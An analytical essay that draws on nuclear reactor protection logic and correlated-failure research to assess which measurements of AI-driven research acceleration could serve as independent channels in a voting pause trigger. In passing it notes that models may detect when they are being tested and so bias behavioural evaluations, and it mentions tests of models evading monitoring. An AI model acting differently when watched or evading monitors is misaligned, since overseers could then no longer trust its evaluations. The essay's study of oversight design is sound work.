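The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the next program is more likely to fail too. In Knight and Leveson's data, a program picked at random failed 0.07 percent of the time, but 1.8 percent of the time when another randomly chosen program had failed.

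Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible inputs. One makes up 99 percent of demands, and every program handles it correctly. On each of the other four, a program's chance of failure is between 10 and 70 percent. A single program fails on 0.58 percent of demands. Two programs both fail on 0.37 percent, which is 110 times as often as they would if they failed independently.

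A majority vote among three programs does even worse in this example, failing on 0.63 percent of demands. More than half of all programs fail on each of two of the rare inputs, so on those inputs a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program. Adding more programs to the vote makes a wrong majority on those inputs even more likely. A rule that can trip without a majority, such as two-out-of-four, is less affected.

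Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to cover authors who use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard under both methods. If they are, the programs fail together more often than independent ones would. If inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independence predicts. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, separating the authors is not enough to achieve this.

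### Estimates for nuclear software

A plant's engineers can't hire 27 teams to measure these quantities, so they have to estimate them another way. *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, by Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and other analysts at the reactor vendor AREVA, describes a simple approach, which is to assume that redundant channels with the same software always fail together. For a trip on a single quantity, such as high pressure, the analysts put the chance of such a failure at about 1 in 100,000 demands. They based the figure on an industry standard's targets for carefully developed systems and adjusted it for the complexity of the function.

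AREVA's processors had run for 250 million hours without a software failure that disabled several of them. Nearly all of that time was presumably normal operation, when no trip was needed. The analysts argue that this record is still relevant because the software performs the same steps in every cycle, whether or not there is an upset. This design protects against overload during an emergency, but not against a wrong instruction in the trip function.

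*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate shared software failures from individual ones. The study, led by Idaho National Laboratory, used a fault tree, a diagram that traces how combinations of component failures can disable a system, to analyze a four-division digital design based on a Korean reactor. Each division had two processors that compared measurements with setpoints. The researchers estimated the chance that software disables one of these processors at 187 in a million.

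| Extent of the software failure | Chance per million demands |
|---|---|
| One processor only | 0.6 |
| Both processors in one division | 106 |
| All eight processors | 80 |

Almost none of the software risk is independent in this model. The split between independent and shared risk comes from engineers' scores for factors such as separation and testing, so it is based more on judgment than on experience. Bao and colleagues also estimated the total risk for each processor from the likelihood of human error during software development.

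Bao and colleagues calculated that the whole system would fail to trip the reactor 1.27 times in a million demands, compared with 4.3 for an older analog system with two trains. Jammed control rods accounted for more than 95 percent of the 1.27. They concluded that shared software failures hardly affect reliability, but this is difficult to reconcile with their inputs. A fault that disables all eight processors is about 60 times as likely as the calculated failure of the whole system, so the model must include some other way to trip the reactor. Manual trips alone would not explain the difference. Even if operators failed to trip the reactor by hand only once in 100 times, shared faults in these processors and in those that count the votes would add nearly 2 failures per million demands, more than the published total.

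Testing a finished system avoids some of this guesswork. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) tested a digital system that controls and protects an experimental cooling loop at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. They simulated the pressures, temperatures and flows in selected accident sequences from the reactor's risk assessment, then fed the resulting signals to the system. In 10,000 different tests they found no software or hardware failure. One apparent failure came from the test equipment and did not recur. A few trips came early or late, probably because of small inaccuracies in the modules that convert the signals.

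With no failures in 10,000 tests, the chance of failure is below about 3 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, provided the tests resemble real demands. To support AREVA's figure of 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. Running the same software in four channels would not reduce the number of tests needed.

US policy has not relied on such numbers alone. In 2018 the NRC reaffirmed that plants must address shared software failures in digital protection systems. For reactor trip and safeguards functions, plants must analyse whether enough different equipment would remain to handle such a failure. In February 2022 the agency proposed letting plants use risk calculations as an alternative, and its commissioners approved the wider policy in May 2023. Bao and colleagues designed their method partly for this purpose, so gaps like the one in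 their fault tree could affect how much backup equipment a plant installs.

### Whether AI models make different mistakes

Cost was long the main obstacle to N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), AI has made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. The same reasoning could apply to judgment, with several AI models answering a question and voting. Both uses depend on whether the models make different mistakes.

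Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of 71 models on HELM, another collection of tests. They also studied how 20 models rated résumés. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing randomly among the wrong options on the Hugging Face questions would agree 12.7 percent of the time, and every pair agreed more often than that. On HELM, 97.5 percent of pairs agreed more often than chance would predict.

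Models from the same developer or with a similar architecture generally agreed more. Two Llama models from Meta, one built on the other, agreed on 97 percent of their shared errors. But accuracy also predicted agreement, and the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, since good models mostly fail on the hard questions. Replacing a weak judge with a better one may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

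Comparison with random guessing may exaggerate how similar the models are, because some wrong answers attract almost every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this. It takes five answers from each model to difficult science questions. Among pairings in which at least one model is wrong, it measures how often both are wrong in the same way. It then compares this rate with the agreement expected from how strongly each question's wrong answers attract other models. The comparison helps explain where shared errors come from, but a vote fails in the same way whether the models or the question caused them.

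*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that when models share errors, even a large panel can agree strongly on a wrong answer. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about one question in seven the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model was right. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because the 15 included weaker models and nobody can be sure which model is best without an answer key.

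Agreement on multiple-choice errors is only indirect evidence about AI systems that serve as separate judges of a yes-or-no question. Two judges who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same cases. Suppose each of four judges misses 10 percent of dangerous results, and two votes are enough to raise an alarm. If the judges err independently, the panel misses 0.4 percent. Now suppose that one in ten dangerous results is hard to judge, that each judge misses half of the hard ones, and that the remaining misses are spread evenly over the rest. Each judge still misses 10 percent overall, but the panel misses 3.2 percent, more than eight times as many. Shared false alarms would weaken the protection against a spurious trigger in the same way.

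### How much independence each kind of separation provides

Separate authorship has the best experimental support, but the gain is limited. Besides the student experiments, Littlewood and colleagues describe a two-version system that professional programmers built to commercial standards, in which the second version masked about 70 percent of the first one's failures. Among AI models, having different developers is weaker evidence of separation, because the most accurate models share errors even when different companies built them.

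Channels built with different methods could in principle fail together less often than independent channels would, since only different methods allow negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller found a negative value in one experiment, but its researchers had planted the errors. In Knight and Leveson's data the correlation was positive. A second method can also be so much less reliable than the first that using it for one channel makes the system worse, however different its mistakes are. Measuring the covariance takes many programs written with each method, which no ordinary project can afford. Designers therefore have good reason to prefer different methods of similar quality, but little basis for quantifying the benefit.

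Measuring different quantities protects against faults that using different authors or methods cannot prevent, such as the misleading water level in the collecting tank at Browns Ferry. Littlewood and colleagues warn that measuring a second quantity makes shared physical failures of sensors and wiring less likely, but does not guarantee that design errors in how the software processes the readings will be independent. For example, engineers who misunderstand an abnormal plant condition may choose the wrong response to both the pressure and the temperature.

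AREVA's analysts allow for this by assuming that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 software failures of one trip function will also disable a different one, depending on how similar their inputs and calculations are. They chose this range by expert judgment because they had little hard data. If each function has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of both failing is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million. Even the lowest figure is 100 times the 1 in 10 billion chance they would have if they failed independently.

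## Observations of AI progress: which measures could serve as channels

Engineers can put a pressure transmitter on a reactor because pressure is precisely defined. An AI trigger, a condition fixed in advance that would start a pause or slowdown in AI development, needs an equally well-defined quantity to measure. The best-developed candidate is how much AI speeds up AI research. AI systems already help build their successors. If this speeds up progress a lot, people may have too little time to test and control one model before the next arrives.

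### Defining the speed-up

The simplest measure is the current rate of progress in AI capabilities divided by the rate before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this ratio in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, so the setpoint, in reactor protection terms, is 2. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

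METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has considered a higher figure. Its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggests that a threefold rise in the pace of progress might show that AI was transforming research productivity.

Another possible ratio is that of researchers' speed with AI to their speed without it. A calculation by Cotra shows that this ratio is much larger for the same laboratory. Suppose capabilities grow at a rate a + c, where a comes from better algorithms and c from more computing power in training. If the total rate doubles while c stays the same, growth from algorithms must rise from a to 2a + c, a multiple of 2 + c/a. Cotra puts this multiple at roughly 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to c between 0.5a and a.

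Better algorithms require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labour. After allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates a multiple of about 4 to 9. Discoveries also become harder as the easy ones run out, so the current figure may be around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report 12. The same laboratory may therefore have a tenfold speed-up of researchers and a twofold speed-up of progress, so a trigger has to specify which ratio it uses.

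### Combined benchmark scores

The best-known public measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organization Epoch AI. It merges many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score for each model. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, the index uses item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on one scale even if no model has taken every test. In the usual form of this theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

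P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A small increase in C raises the score in proportion to P(1 − P). That product is 0.25 when a model gets half the questions right and 0.0475 when it gets 95 percent right. A nearly solved benchmark is therefore only about a fifth as sensitive to progress as one of middling difficulty.

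Faulty questions limit a benchmark further. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a once-standard test. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting it. The index needs a steady supply of harder tests, which are difficult to make. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say the capabilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

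New readings arrive when developers release new models. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. Each score is uncertain by several points. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, has a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that rate doubled, the record would gain an extra 3.5 points in a quarter, about half the width of Gemini 3 Pro's interval. Telling a real speed-up from noise would therefore take several models and probably more than one quarter.

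Epoch AI has already found that ECI began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. On METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks models can complete by how long they take people, the acceleration came in October 2024 and was only 40 percent. Epoch AI regards the two results as consistent. If both measures were channels with a setpoint of twice the earlier pace, however, ECI would have come close to tripping and the time horizon would not.

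The acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused it. A benchmark index can show that progress has sped up but not why, so it can test only the first of Anthropic's two conditions.

### An assessment with inside access

An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal records can look for the cause as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main example so far. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the work took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees, who were at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed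 internal data on benchmarks, computing power used in training, headcount and AI use.

Most of METR's published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The baseline is the rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis | Current rate as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
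| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also possible |

METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is now 1.9 times the baseline, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. A setpoint of 2 falls inside METR's interval, so whether the channel trips depends on whether its rule uses the central estimate or the upper end, and on whether it counts the whole increase or only the part due to AI.

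The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. That explanation fails once the internal models are included. Estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 as newer models were added. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's published data as a jump at Mythos followed by faster progress, and found that the new slope was 1.63 times the old one.

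The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce it, though other factors besides AI probably helped in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of progress in 2024 and then held the new rate. Anthropic's did the same about a year later, so Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. On that account, the speed-up is real but was not caused by AI systems doing research, so a trigger that counts only AI's contribution should not trip.

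If METR considered this view, its reasons for rejecting it may rest on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers progress faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its judgment on the question that matters most to Anthropic's second condition.

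Anthropic also controlled the scope. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

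The assessment took eleven weeks and has produced one reading. Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting independent evaluators on a continuing basis, which could make such readings regular.

### What developers report about themselves

Developers can measure their own progress continuously, but they also decide how to describe it. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

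METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Using figures in the report's private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, which is 1.5 percent below the setpoint. METR and Anthropic used the same quantity, the same instrument and nearly the same number, but they disagreed about how to describe the result. Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer, wrote the public description.

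In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might imminently meet the threshold. On November 6, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing on November 10. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. A declaration based on expectation can come earlier than one based on measurement, but an outsider can't test an expectation the way a technician tests a bistable.

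Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October 2026, reporting no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on November 29, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

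These statements may describe different quantities. If older sources of progress are yielding less, AI can contribute a great deal while the overall rate stays the same. Google DeepMind had also released newer models by the time of the interview. Incentives could also explain the difference, since a company has reason to play down self-improvement in a risk report and to advertise it when promoting new models. A trigger based on such statements would need to specify the measurement in advance, so that no one could choose between the two descriptions afterwards.

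Records of real work give lower readings than benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the task lengths that forecasters infer from ECI scores. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the inferred lengths were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as in Google's. Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while real research is messier. A channel that used work records would therefore need its own setpoint.

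Attempts to measure individual researchers have had more basic problems. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic seemed to report a fourfold rise in productivity without making clear what that meant or how seriously it had conducted the survey.

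METR (2026) had trouble comparing software developers working with and without AI, even though an experiment should be more reliable than a survey. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably record the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once. The refusals probably made the measured speed-up too low. In reactor terms, this is a non-fail-safe failure, because the more AI helps developers, the fewer will give it up for an experiment, and the further the measured speed-up falls below the true value.

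Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. The first measure could help show the cause of a speed-up, though a high AI share of the research does not prove that progress is faster.

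### Prediction error on text

Large language models begin as predictors of text. In this first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Its average error on N tokens that it has not seen in training is the loss, or log-perplexity,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed this as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. It sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and is available before a model goes through reinforcement learning.

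OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, a sevenfold acceleration. The latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68. If the recent trend continues, the unreleased model's successors will enter that range in two and a half months and leave it in four.

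Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross agreed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This is close to an AI pause trigger, though it is based on the level of capability rather than the speed of research. A loss reading could contribute to a trigger based on either.

Loss figures from different companies are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.8 per token with four characters to a token, and another has 0.6 with three. Both have a loss of 0.2 per character, so the second is no better at prediction. Converting to loss per character is simple, but every company would also have to measure loss on the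 same text and keep that text out of training.

Even OpenAI's own series may contain such an error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company changed how it divides text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and that its sample of unseen text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through later stages of training.

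*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to the proposal, raises three objections. The first is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, lists the losses of several OpenAI models beside their AECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
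|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Loss and AECI have almost no correlation among the first four models, but the correlation is −0.98 across ten Anthropic models for which Kaplan published both figures. Any two measures that improve steadily over the years will correlate strongly, so this does not show that one could replace the other. A trigger depends on changes in the speed of progress, and the two measures show different changes.

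Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how they finish pretraining. Customers do not pay for low loss. To lower a benchmark index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors would detect more easily than a manipulated loss. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated tests, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for its smallest current model to 2.67 for its largest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested.

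Anthropic has both a commercial and a scientific interest in this dispute. The loss figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 come from OpenAI, but the models' capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index. Mowshowitz's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 supports the same objection without that index, so loss should not be the only channel. It could still be a good one among several. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning alongside benchmark scores, evaluations of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of AI's role in research.

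OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster, but ECI shows no comparable change, and there are several possible explanations. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, meaning longer answers and more reasoning. If so, loss and ECI measure different abilities. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of ordinary human research at once. In that case, the drop in loss would be real but would not be evidence of faster research.

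The losses of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. From Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), the rate was 0.022 a year, practically unchanged. If the end point is instead Anthropic's unreleased November model, with a loss of 0.225, the rate is 0.043, about double. Part of that doubling may come from the dates. In August, three months before it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic already had an internal model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2. A channel needs to date all its models by the same rule, because a series that dates old models by release and new ones by completion will exaggerate recent progress.

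### Computing power and revenue

Computing power is the most physical of the candidate measures, and it does not depend on test questions or on how a model behaves. Several laws already use it, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can also partly check it, because other companies have records of the chips and electricity.

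A channel on training compute would have given no warning of the speed-up at Anthropic, however, just as the float switches gave none at Browns Ferry. Most Claude models released in 2026, including those that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish, quoted by 机器之心. Better algorithms have driven most of the gains. Kaplan even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers from the same evidence that growth in research labour has accelerated while growth in computing power has not.

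Computing power is still useful for finding the cause of a speed-up. Anthropic's second condition requires evidence that faster growth in inputs does not explain the speed-up, and METR needed compute data to reach that conclusion. Epoch AI also combines its index with estimates of training compute to distinguish gains due to larger training runs from gains due to better software. A trigger could therefore use compute to check the other channels without giving it a vote. Experiments and the production of training data also use compute, so the check would have to cover more than single training runs.

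Revenue is an even less direct measure of AI progress. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does. Revenue also reflects prices and demand. Its advantage is that accountants produce the figures for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and auditors check them when a company is listed.

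### Causes that several measures share

Anthropic's declaration, METR's assessment and the Epoch index are closely connected, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organization. Anthropic built its own index, AECI, from Epoch AI's code. It covers about 300 models, mostly with data from Epoch AI, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. METR then based its main published estimate on AECI. An error in the method would affect all three sources, like an error in the shared pressure sensor of the boiler that Jahanian and colleagues analysed.

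METR and Anthropic also rely on the same company data, and Anthropic chooses what to disclose and has the right to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February risk report already relied substantially on internal test suites and monitoring that outsiders could not see. METR adds a second reader with different interests, but it reads largely the same instrument. The redacted evidence may be more independent than AECI, but nobody outside the two organizations can check.

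Benchmarks also share errors. Several may draw on similar questions, and published questions can end up in training data and raise scores on many tests at once. If the errors in 100 benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent benchmarks, since 100/(1 + 99 × 0.5) is about 2. AI judges that score open-ended answers may add further shared errors. Models also often detect signs that they are being tested, which could bias all behavioural tests in the same direction.

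Benchmarks can agree without sharing an error. The Epoch index assigns each model a single capability value, assuming that one common factor explains most of its benchmark scores. If so, different benchmarks should agree, just as four transmitters on the same pressurizer should. But real ability and a training method that makes models good at tests can both produce a high correlation among scores, and telling them apart requires a measure that does not use benchmarks.

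| Candidate | Who produces it | What it shares with other candidates | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, from tests of released models | Code and data with AECI; benchmarks with most capability tests | Saturation, leaked questions, delay until release |
| METR's assessment | METR, inside Anthropic | AECI, and Anthropic's access and redaction rules | Uncertain cause, little public evidence |
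| Anthropic's declaration | Anthropic | AECI and internal data with METR's assessment | The company judges its own threshold |
| Records of AI's work at OpenAI and Google | Each company | Company control of data; no benchmark questions | Definitions of a task or a contribution may change |
| Pretraining loss | Each developer, or an evaluator with access | The pretrained model with benchmark scores; company control | Reinforcement learning left out, easy to make worse |
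| Training compute | Developers, partly open to outside checks | An influence on loss and benchmark scores | No reading of better algorithms |
| Revenue | Company accounts | Little beyond the models themselves | Prices, demand and changes in market share |

The Epoch index and training compute are nearly independent instruments, since they use different data and outsiders can help produce both. But compute does not respond to the kind of speed-up METR found, so the pair would provide only one useful vote on it. Among measures that do respond, the best pair is probably the Epoch index and pretraining loss, if an outside evaluator measured the loss on text that developers had never seen. The index uses benchmark questions after reinforcement learning, while pretraining loss involves neither benchmarks nor reinforcement learning. Developers also have opposite incentives, because high benchmark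 scores attract customers, while a limit on loss would reward a company for appearing weaker.

Records of the work AI actually does would pair well with either measure if evaluators could check them, but they would have to come from the same company as the measure. Google DeepMind's steady rate of progress is no evidence against a speed-up at Anthropic, just as the pressure in one reactor doesn't indicate the pressure in another.

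## What a two-out-of-four AI trigger would require

Several published proposals would slow or pause AI development based on more than one measurement, and some would have outsiders do the measuring, but none appears to specify a vote.

### Proposals with several indicators or outside checks

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, Kaplan's reply to OpenAI combines three indicators: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Because these are different quantities, correct signals on two of them could not be combined into one vote, as with the steam leak in the Combustion Engineering plant. AI that had doubled the pace of research but was still easy to monitor might register on only one indicator. Each indicator would therefore need its own channels and its own vote.

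The proposal by OpenAI's Pachocki for common limits includes less outside checking. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that each company would score itself on its own private code, and that neither of OpenAI's two essays on the subject mentions outside checks.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a preliminary research note, describes a dangerous level of capability and several early warning signs of it. A company that observed the signs would have to pause unless it already had certain protections. The note's summary doesn't specify how many signs would be enough to require a pause.

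To cover missing evidence, the AI developer Magic promises to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Magic with a clear policy on this point, but scores the company's wider commitment to pause at only 25 percent because Magic has not defined how much mitigation would be enough or exactly what would start a pause.

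Another proposal, from *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, is to halt when AI can complete half of the tasks that take people two months, as judged by an independent body using a single measurement, METR's time horizon. This would replace the threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which treats a fivefold acceleration between model generations, sustained for several months, as a critical sign of self-improvement. The paper objects that OpenAI's threshold comes too late, since seven months at five times the usual pace bring almost three years of progress, and that OpenAI certifies the result itself.

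In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The company's own threshold is the closest thing to a vote, because it requires both a doubled pace and AI as a plausible cause, but these are different conditions and each is assessed only once. The second condition prevents a response to a speed-up that AI did not cause, but an error on either condition is enough to miss an AI-driven speed-up.

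### Turning the reactor rules into requirements

The reactor rules suggest six requirements for an AI trigger. Each channel needs a defined quantity and setpoint. The channels need separate data, staff, funding and access, and at least one should be of a different kind from the others. The voting rule must be set in advance, the link from the vote to a pause needs testing, and the trigger needs a default for missing data. This list is an inference from the reactor evidence, and no developer or regulator has adopted it.

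Defining the pace of progress means deciding in advance which models count, how to date them and which earlier period is the baseline. All four channels must also measure the same company. If two measured Anthropic and two measured Google DeepMind, a speed-up at one company could produce at most two calls for a pause, and missing either one would block the trigger.

The setpoint has to be lower than the limit it protects. Suppose the limit is twice the baseline pace. A channel that tripped only at readings of 2 or more would miss a true pace of exactly 2 about half the time, because random error makes about half the readings too low. METR's 95 percent interval for Anthropic, from 1.5 to 2.8, implies a typical error of about 16 percent. With that error, a setpoint of 1.63 would cut those misses to 10 percent. The channel would also trip on 5 percent of readings at a true pace of 1.25 and on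 30 percent at 1.5. METR's central estimate of 1.9 would have tripped it.

Separate access is the hardest requirement to meet. A company controls who sees its internal models and records, so one decision could cut off every channel that depends on them. At least one channel should therefore work without the company's permission, as the Epoch index does for released models. But such a channel gives late readings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The four channels together need measurements from both inside and outside the company.

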